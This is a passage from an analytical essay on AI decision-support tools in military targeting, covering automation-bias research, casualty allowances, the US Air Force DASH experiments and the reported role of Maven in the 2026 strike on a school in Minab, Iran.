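Researchers have measured how order and defaults affect people's choices, though mostly in civilian life. Bing Pan and colleagues reported in 2007 that students using Google tended to choose links near the top of the page even when the researchers had put less relevant results first. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42 percent of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82 percent when they had to opt out.

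A targeting officer has training, legal duties and often a lawyer nearby, so these figures can't be applied directly to strikes. But they are a reason to test whether officers pick the jet because it suits the task or because it is at the top of the list. The Pentagon could do this in an exercise by shuffling the ranking for half the officers and comparing their choices with the other half's. If it has run such a test on Maven, it hasn't published the result. The same exercise could test the effect of defaults by preselecting the top match for some officers and making others select an option themselves.

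The effect of the displayed criteria is less well established, and the case for it rests mostly on argument. If the table above had no columns for civilian deaths, the jet would look like the best choice because it is the fastest option and the most likely to succeed. An officer could still ask for the forecast of civilian deaths, but would have to remember to do so.

The bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade shows how a narrow question can fail to reveal a problem. Artificial Bureaucracy retells an account by Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer. On the night of the strike, an analyst phoned headquarters to express doubts. The planners had the wrong building, but headquarters asked specifically about collateral damage, and the analyst couldn't articulate a concern about that. The strike went ahead and killed three Chinese journalists.

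The influence of missing options is also a matter of argument and would be hard to measure in a real war, because investigators would have to reconstruct what the software could have shown. An officer who sees three options may assume that the software considered thirty and kept the best. Even if it did, it considered only ways of striking soon with the assets in its database. A ranking also doesn't show the size of the gaps between options. First and second place may be four seconds or forty minutes apart, and the officer has to read the figures to find out which.

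Some observational evidence on the effect of taking more time comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied the coalition's air operations centre, where British and American officers led different shifts. Artificial Bureaucracy reports his finding that the British leaders reconsidered risks more methodically before approving strikes, and that their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The slower pace may have prevented mistakes, but the tighter British rules of engagement could have done so on their own. The British may also have handled different targets.

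The rate the Army hopes for leaves little time for such reconsideration. If a cell of 20 people shared a thousand decisions an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer might compare three rows of a table in that time, but would probably need longer to ask whether the warehouse shift is about to end and get an answer.

### What a collateral damage estimate contains

To estimate civilian deaths, staff use the weapon and the aim point to work out the area where blast or fragments could kill people. They look for civilian buildings in that area and estimate how many people are inside, often from tables of typical population density by building type and time of day. If the figure is high, they can rerun the estimate with a smaller weapon, a delayed fuse or a different angle of attack. Without these estimates, an officer can't know that the drone would kill fewer people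 than the jet.

Each step adds uncertainty. The weapon may miss, and the building may be weaker than the staff assume. Estimates often leave out secondary explosions, which could do more harm than the bomb if the target is a launcher loaded with a fuelled missile. They also often leave out later deaths, such as those caused when a strike cuts off a clinic's electricity. They count only people the attacker believes to be civilians, so if the truck is actually a crane, the estimate doesn't include its driver.

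The number of people present is often the least reliable figure. One of the officers who spoke to Abraham about Gaza said the army estimated how many people were in a house from its usual number of residents and the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, the program counted five people in a house that usually held ten. But families usually leave or stay together, so a house might be empty, or it might hold two families that had fled from somewhere else. The officer said the army had watched houses to check in earlier operations, but didn't in this war, to save time.

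An average can also leave out what the attacker most needs to know. A forecast of seven deaths could mean that people are certainly there and between 2 and 15 of them will die. It could also mean a 65 percent chance that the warehouse is empty and a 35 percent chance that 20 people are inside and will all be killed. In the second case, somebody could find out by watching the door for ten minutes. The forecast would then become either zero or 20, and the commander's decision might change. If the launcher isn't about to leave or fire, the duty to take feasible precautions gives the commander a strong reason to wait and check.

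### Why "excessive" is not a number

Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle whether an attack is proportionate. Civilian harm includes injuries and damage to property as well as deaths. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the treaty sets no ratio between them. An attack expected to kill four civilians may be lawful when the launcher is about to fire at a crowded city, and clearly excessive when the launcher has no missiles and its crew has abandoned it.

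The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia thought the comparison should be the one a "reasonable military commander" would make. This standard leaves room for disagreement, but some judgements are unreasonable on any view. A court must judge commanders on what they knew, or should have found out, before the strike.

Without a formula, an outsider will find it difficult to tell whether a commander who approves a strike with 12 expected deaths and refuses another with three weighed both carefully or neither. This is part of the appeal of Vestner's proposal that states should spell out their standards in advance. Commanders also need numbers as inputs, because nobody can judge whether a strike would be excessive without some idea of whether four or 40 people will die.

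### Calculation and judgement

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations". Dorsey argues that these systems turn legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models, and that commanders under time pressure come to rely on the results. Commanders may become less able to judge for themselves, and may approve attacks that an algorithm appears to justify but the law forbids. Dorsey thinks civilian harm could increase because the software also makes targeting faster and larger in scale. The note presents AI as a new stage in an older trend towards measuring war in numbers.

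Dorsey's argument is about what could happen to commanders' reasoning, and Dorsey doesn't measure whether it does. Dorsey also accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians by preventing violations of the law.

Palantir's engineers emphasise that benefit. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes their Collateral Concern Check, which searches the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the global No Strike List, and the military customer chooses the radius, the other databases and how many times the check must run during the targeting process. Because the No Strike List can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone-location data, social media posts, and photographs or videos from aid organisations. Much of this material comes in formats that staff couldn't search by hand in the time available. A related tool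 marks possible civilians in imagery for an officer to confirm or reject.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told the magazine that AI could help armed forces improve their record. She also wants better models of how a weapon affects local building materials and vital infrastructure. But she sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the need to assess the area around a target thoroughly.

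Dorsey and Palantir are partly talking about different things. A search for nearby schools supplies a fact, and the commander still has to decide how to act on it. Dorsey's worry applies more strongly to a tool that labels a strike acceptable, or to a commander who treats an empty search result as permission. "No civilian sites found" may mean that there are none, that the databases don't list them, or that the search radius was 100 metres and a clinic is 130 metres away. A tool could reduce this risk by showing the radius, the databases it searched and the date of each entry beside the result.

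Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, welcomes such tools but says that policy restrictions held commanders back more than a lack of technology. In those first months, he says, every bomb needed the approval of the four-star general who led Central Command, and the United States passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asks. Nobody can answer that, but he is right that declining to strike can also lead to deaths. He also says he wouldn't use these tools against an invasion fleet in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. A Defense Department official who spoke to the magazine disagreed, saying that anything that made such a war even slightly less of a humanitarian disaster was worth considering.

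### Casualty allowances

As well as estimating civilian deaths, some armed forces have set the number of expected deaths a commander may accept without higher approval. The United States called this number the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. It was reportedly 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the later campaign against the Islamic State, it varied with the type of target and the population density around it. It was sometimes zero, so any strike expected to kill a civilian needed higher approval. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the value from its doctrine.

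The American figure determined who had to approve a strike and was never meant to define what was proportionate. A strike expected to kill two civilians could be excessive if the target was a single empty truck, and one expected to kill 31 could be lawful if the target was important enough. Critics usually say that commanders come to think of the figure as the acceptable number of deaths. This is plausible because psychologists have repeatedly shown that an initial number pulls later judgements towards it, a tendency called anchoring. But the criticism remains an inference from other settings until somebody measures the effect in commanders.

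A very low allowance for civilian harm can also delay strikes. Deptula says planners in 2015 told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Some of the checks made during that time may have saved lives.

The reports about Gaza describe much higher allowances. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in a passage on a *Washington Post* investigation, states that the Israeli military reportedly raised its threshold from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. Officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative whom Lavender had marked, and that it several times authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. Fifteen civilian deaths are far harder to justify for a junior fighter than for someone who directs a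 large part of the enemy's forces.

In 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that its procedures require an individual assessment of the advantage and expected harm for each target. If officers did this every time, the allowance would have worked like the American value, as a limit on their authority. If they treated any figure below the allowance as approved, nobody had judged whether a given strike was proportionate. The published accounts don't show how often each happened.

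An allowance for each strike also doesn't limit the total. A hundred strikes that each stay within an allowance of 15 could kill 1,500 civilians without any one needing higher approval. The allowance also removes a reason to compare the options that fall below it. With an allowance of 15, all three options for the launcher have average forecasts within the limit, and a ranking by speed still puts the deadliest one first. If the allowance were zero, all three would go to a more senior commander, who might ask when the warehouse closes.

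## How people respond to machine recommendations

People who get advice from a machine can follow it when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which is algorithm aversion. An officer shows automation bias by approving a strike on a crane because the software has labelled it a launcher, and algorithm aversion by dismissing the software's correct warning that the warehouse beside the crane is full of people.

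Armed forces have had fatal accidents both from trusting machines too much and from trusting them too little. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members were reporting that it was descending. Some of them may therefore have misread or misreported the data rather than distrusted the machine, and lessons about trusting computers would do little to prevent such errors.

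In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to errors in the system that tracks aircraft and identifies them as friend or enemy, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

### A survey in nine countries

Accidents can't show how common either error is. To measure that, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

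In each of the ten rounds, the participant answered first. A supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change the original one. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. One of the nine conditions included no advice and no chance to change answers.

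People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. These rates count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the drop to 16 percent could mean that the people with the most knowledge and experience resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice too.

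### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated correct advice from incorrect advice and used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

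Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. After adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

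The second pair of figures is about twice the first because it counts only the rounds in which the advice was wrong. The lower figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public), and the advice was right in about half of those. Cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9 percent of the 516 rounds but 7.8 percent of the roughly 258 in which the advice was wrong. The same calculation for the public gives 18 percent, so the statistical adjustment changed very little. The higher pair is the better estimate of how often a reviewer will let a machine's error through. The cadets' rate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent) because it rests on so few cases.

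The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted correct advice as rejected whenever the participant didn't switch, and acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of confidence rather than distrust. The totals suggest that the count also includes rounds in which the advice agreed with a correct first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 516 in the study. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so they probably had nothing to change in most rounds with correct advice. The 44 percent therefore doesn't measure the share of cadets who turned down good advice that contradicted them, and it only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common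 than automation bias.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain why cadets followed bad advice less often, but they say they can't prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it in 2025. Of the cadets invited, 45 percent volunteered, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got 52 percent of the practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 50, so they had good reason to take advice.

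The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, so neither seems to explain it. They also didn't predict who would follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against the theory that knowing about AI protects people from automation bias. It remains unclear what about West Point made the difference.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested tool is sensible, but officers who do so depend on the description being true. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one.

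The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, and also more likely to think it dangerous. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans. Kahn and colleagues cite similar findings by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, whose military participants trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Questionnaire answers are limited evidence of what an officer will do during an operation. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a test some years ago in which a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

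### What the aircraft task leaves out

The participants formed their own view before seeing any advice, whereas analysts using Maven see its yellow boxes from the start. Participants also chose between two labels, one of which was always correct, while an officer with a ranked list may have several acceptable options or none. They did not have to decide legal questions, such as whether a civilian was taking a direct part in hostilities, and their mistakes could not kill anyone.

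The experiment also measured only one form of automation bias, acting on bad advice. The other form is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. If software doesn't mark a clinic near the target, an officer may assume there isn't one. Participants couldn't make this kind of mistake because they could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice.

### When there is nothing to check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a simulation of drone strikes. Each participant saw a series of eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen,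 gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed with the participant at random.

The 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. People who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers.

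This looks very different from the cadets' 8.3 percent. Part of the gap comes from how the studies counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the West Point figure includes rounds in which wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice scores, their rate on Holbrook's basis would be about 10 percent. The rest of the gap probably has more to do with the task. A cadet who doubted the advice could compare the picture with the guide, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. Time pressure on the decision doesn't explain the result, because they could take as long as they liked to decide. Extra time may therefore do little to help a targeting officer who has nothing new to look at.

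When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers, and their confidence rose by an average of 16 percent, even though the agreement was random and gave them no information about whether they were right. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, describes how this could harm civilians. Software that assesses threats from the way people move might flag a man because of his unusual gait. An officer who already finds him suspicious for the same reason is unlikely to notice the mistake, and the software's result would look like independent confirmation.

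Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied a choice with no correct answer to look up. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Total deaths ranged from four million, if all the civilians died, to six million, if all the soldiers did.

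After the assistant advised minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the rate was nearly the same whether the assistant was a robot (49 percent) or a human (48 percent). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their original answer. No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, cadets who changed their answers twice in one session probably don't have settled views on how to weigh civilian lives. A recommendation could also influence a judgement about proportionality.

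### The DASH experiments

These studies all test one piece of advice at a time. The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) more closely resemble the work of a targeting cell. In each one, software companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside air battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

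The second DASH, in July 2025, dealt with matching weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six companies and one military team took part, and the final runs compared crews working alone with crews using AI tools. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes software that turned each order into a ranked list of weapons for the battle manager to choose from, often with reasons for the ranking.

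Officials gave different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the machines took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which makes the machines 120 times faster. He also said the machines produced ten courses of action while the crew produced three. Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour.

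That is about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager who spent 20 seconds on each would need 100 minutes, so in practice the ranking determines which ones anyone considers. The order matters more when some of the options are bad. The Air Force said the software's error rate was similar to that of humans, but about 30 percent of one company's recommendations were not valid. A single fix would have cut that share to under 10 percent. Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

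In the third DASH, in September 2025, the tools planned whole courses of action for operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that people took around 19 minutes and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were valid.

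The comparison favoured the software in several ways. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read them. The 97 percent figure is also the score of just one of several tools, compared with the typical human result. The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in July, and staff added its effects by hand.

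Even so, a gap between 48 and 97 percent is large. If it held in combat, officers who routinely replaced the software's plans with their own would get worse tactical results than officers who accepted them. It is unclear from the published results whether the evaluators considered the law or civilian harm, so a plan rated valid in DASH could still be an unlawful attack.

The later experiments have moved towards combining tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a May 2026 experiment that linked three functions: identifying possible targets, matching weapons to them and generating courses of action. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. Linking tools can also compound their mistakes. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time, and their errors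 were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

The next DASH, in July 2026, had companies build tools to automate "target action recommendations", according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command). The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the exercise. These changes would be a good test of whether operators notice when a previously permitted option is no longer allowed, but the article gives no performance figures.

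Across the series, the Air Force has published how fast the tools are and how many of their options were valid, but not how often operators chose an invalid option or overruled a good one. Its researchers at the 711th Human Performance Wing recorded operators' performance and workload, so they may be able to work out these figures. Without them, nobody outside the Air Force can tell whether the battle managers were correcting the software or approving its options. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* suggests that a pilot who gets a rapid list of targets in combat might not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and DASH could test it by putting a protected object on the list.

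### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Governments have mostly turned to training. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems so they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging, but they would be stronger evidence for training if researchers had randomly assigned some cadets to it and compared them with the rest. Kahn and colleagues also recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with officers later in their careers, whose habits may differ from those of 22-year-old students.

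Having people answer before they see the advice is easy and creates a record of how often the machine changes their minds. It doesn't guarantee independent judgment, since Holbrook's participants answered first and still gave way more often than not. None of the military experiments included a group that saw the advice first. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first may therefore reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. Whether that is a good trade depends on which error is worse, and this varies with the recommendation. Civilians can die when someone wrongly accepts a proposed target or wrongly rejects a warning about a hospital.

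Independent checks have better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it themselves. For the truck beside the warehouse, a second analyst could examine the radio signals without knowing that the software had labelled the truck a launcher. Having both analysts start from the yellow box would be a weaker check, as would the 20-second reviews reported for Lavender.

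Explanations from the software are less dependable. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The battle managers in the second DASH said the reasons given for a ranking increased their confidence. This helps only if they were more confident about the good options than about the bad ones, and the Air Force hasn't reported whether they were.

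Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate tool can still be worth having, even if it makes reviewers complacent. Suppose one tool is wrong 10 times in 100 and its reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, so four get through. If a better tool is wrong only twice in 100 and its reviewers catch just 20 percent, one or two get through. But those reviewers contribute much less, and they may not notice if the tool's accuracy drops when the army moves it to a new region.

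There is little evidence that requiring a person to approve each recommendation solves the problem, because participants in all of these experiments had the final say, including those who followed the random robot. An army that relies on approval could measure how well it works by slipping cranes mislabelled as launchers into a training exercise and counting how many the officers approve.

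## The strike on the school in Minab

A US missile strike on a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. American planners had listed the building as a naval facility, and nobody who handled the target's file stopped the attack.

### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a two-storey building that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Accounts differ slightly on when it became a school. An Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the conversion more than a decade before the strike, while UN investigators, cited in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, say the school had been operating since 2016. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg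 investigation in the Los Angeles Times, describes satellite images showing walls and separate entrances that seem to have been finished by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

The building was visibly a school, with signs, murals and a playground. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers who worked on the base next door, and others came from the town. All the pupils were civilians, regardless of their parents' jobs.

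In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times, explains that this tool had no link to MIDB, the official database from which the United States develops targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody changed its entry.

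### The attack and the death toll

The strike came on a Saturday morning, during the school week. The provincial governor gave the time as about 10:45, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. According to the UN mission's report, as quoted in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the first struck the lower floor and the second the upper floor soon afterward, after children had moved there. Satellite photographs described by The Philadelphia Inquirer in March show that blasts also hit at least five buildings in the Guard compound.

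Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200. In March, Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people had been killed, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026), and Human Rights Watch (2026) gave the same number. Later that month, the UN human rights chief cited "a reported 168" (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child.

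Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, but by September its figure was more than 150, including at least 123 children. The later counts agree closely, though some may share a source. The UN mission's total, for instance, reportedly comes from Iranian officials.

### What the Pentagon's inquiry reportedly found

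Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), ordered an inquiry in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Centcom received the results in April. Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times). Hegseth told a reporter on 20 October that the Pentagon would release it "when it's time" (Rupar, 2026). The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

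The public therefore knows the findings mainly through officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said small failures had accumulated, beginning with old intelligence. Bloomberg, citing *The New York Times*, also reports that targeting officials were using imagery nobody had updated for seven years.

Seven-year-old pictures would date from about 2019, when the wall had stood for two years and the painted playground was visible in commercial images. Yet the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says the imagery did not show the school. If so, the pictures may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings. Or the school may have been visible but nobody recognised it, in which case newer pictures alone might not have prevented the strike.

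The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and the resulting deadline left little time to examine and finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry said Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, as part of cuts that removed roughly 90 percent of such staff across several Pentagon teams. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, which the officials blamed on both the cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory, and it would have included mapping the civilian surroundings. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether the review would have raised doubts about the building.

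The officials also said that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in a target's file. This resembles the form of automation bias in which people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. One possible reason is that Palantir's marketing advertised warnings about ageing intelligence. It is unknown whether Centcom's version of Maven had such warnings or had them switched on.

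### Old data or too much trust in AI

Former senior intelligence officials told Bloomberg about weaknesses in targeting data that were much older than Maven. In the mid-2010s, some of the data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the United States took more than a year to update its critical targeting information there. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies". MIDB's replacement is years behind schedule.

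On this reading, people failed to update a record and then bombed the site it described, a mistake they could also have made with a paper file.

Old data is only part of the explanation for Minab, because the pace of an air campaign affects how much damage old data can do. If one target record in 500 describes a building that has since become civilian, an air force that strikes 50 recorded targets a day will hit such a building about once every ten days, and it can stop and recheck the rest after the first mistake. At 1,000 strikes a day, it will hit about two on the first day. If Maven made that pace possible, it increased the harm that uncorrected entries could do, even if the software worked as designed.

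Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir may well be right about the contract, but its answer also means that some officers were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir considers someone else's responsibility.

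After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. No figures are available for how many errors they find or miss. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible but doesn't show that Palantir had previously been obliged to provide one.

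Whether the new check would have caught the error at Minab depends on what data it can read. MIDB listed the site as a Guard facility, and a program that looked for contradictions only within that entry might have found none. It would have needed the analyst's 2019 remarks, newer images, or public sources such as online maps. In June the Pentagon introduced an AI project meant to make such comparisons. Officers may also check less for themselves now that Maven does look for stale intelligence.

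### The UN mission and the American response

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel created by the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on 17 September. It had interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and munitions evidence. It concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

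In the law of armed conflict, "indiscriminate" covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, even when the weapons hit the building they were aimed at, as both missiles did here. The mission based its finding on the duty to verify targets. It said that the failure to update the databases and confirm what the building was "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States knew of a substantial risk that it was striking a civilian object. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly.

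The difficult part of this finding is what the planners knew. If they honestly believed the building was a naval facility and had no reason to doubt it, they made a mistake, which may have been negligent. Bloomberg's report that the analyst's remarks never reached commanders partly supports them. But anyone who knew the age of the imagery had a reason for doubt, and officers who expected Maven to catch outdated files evidently knew that files could be outdated. They may have thought the software had dealt with the risk, and a court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable. Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for this crime.

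*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, states that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This claim needs caution because The Times of Israel's account of the same UN report does not include it, and Bloomberg's sources describe an outdated entry for a facility. If the Reuters report is right, the planners also had to verify the commander's presence, which gave them another reason to look at the building that morning.

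The mission cannot prosecute anyone, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would use. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school. His June statement could be true even if the mission is right about the point of impact, because the planners could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper told Congress in May only that the strike "correlated" with an American missile.

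### Who could have caught the error

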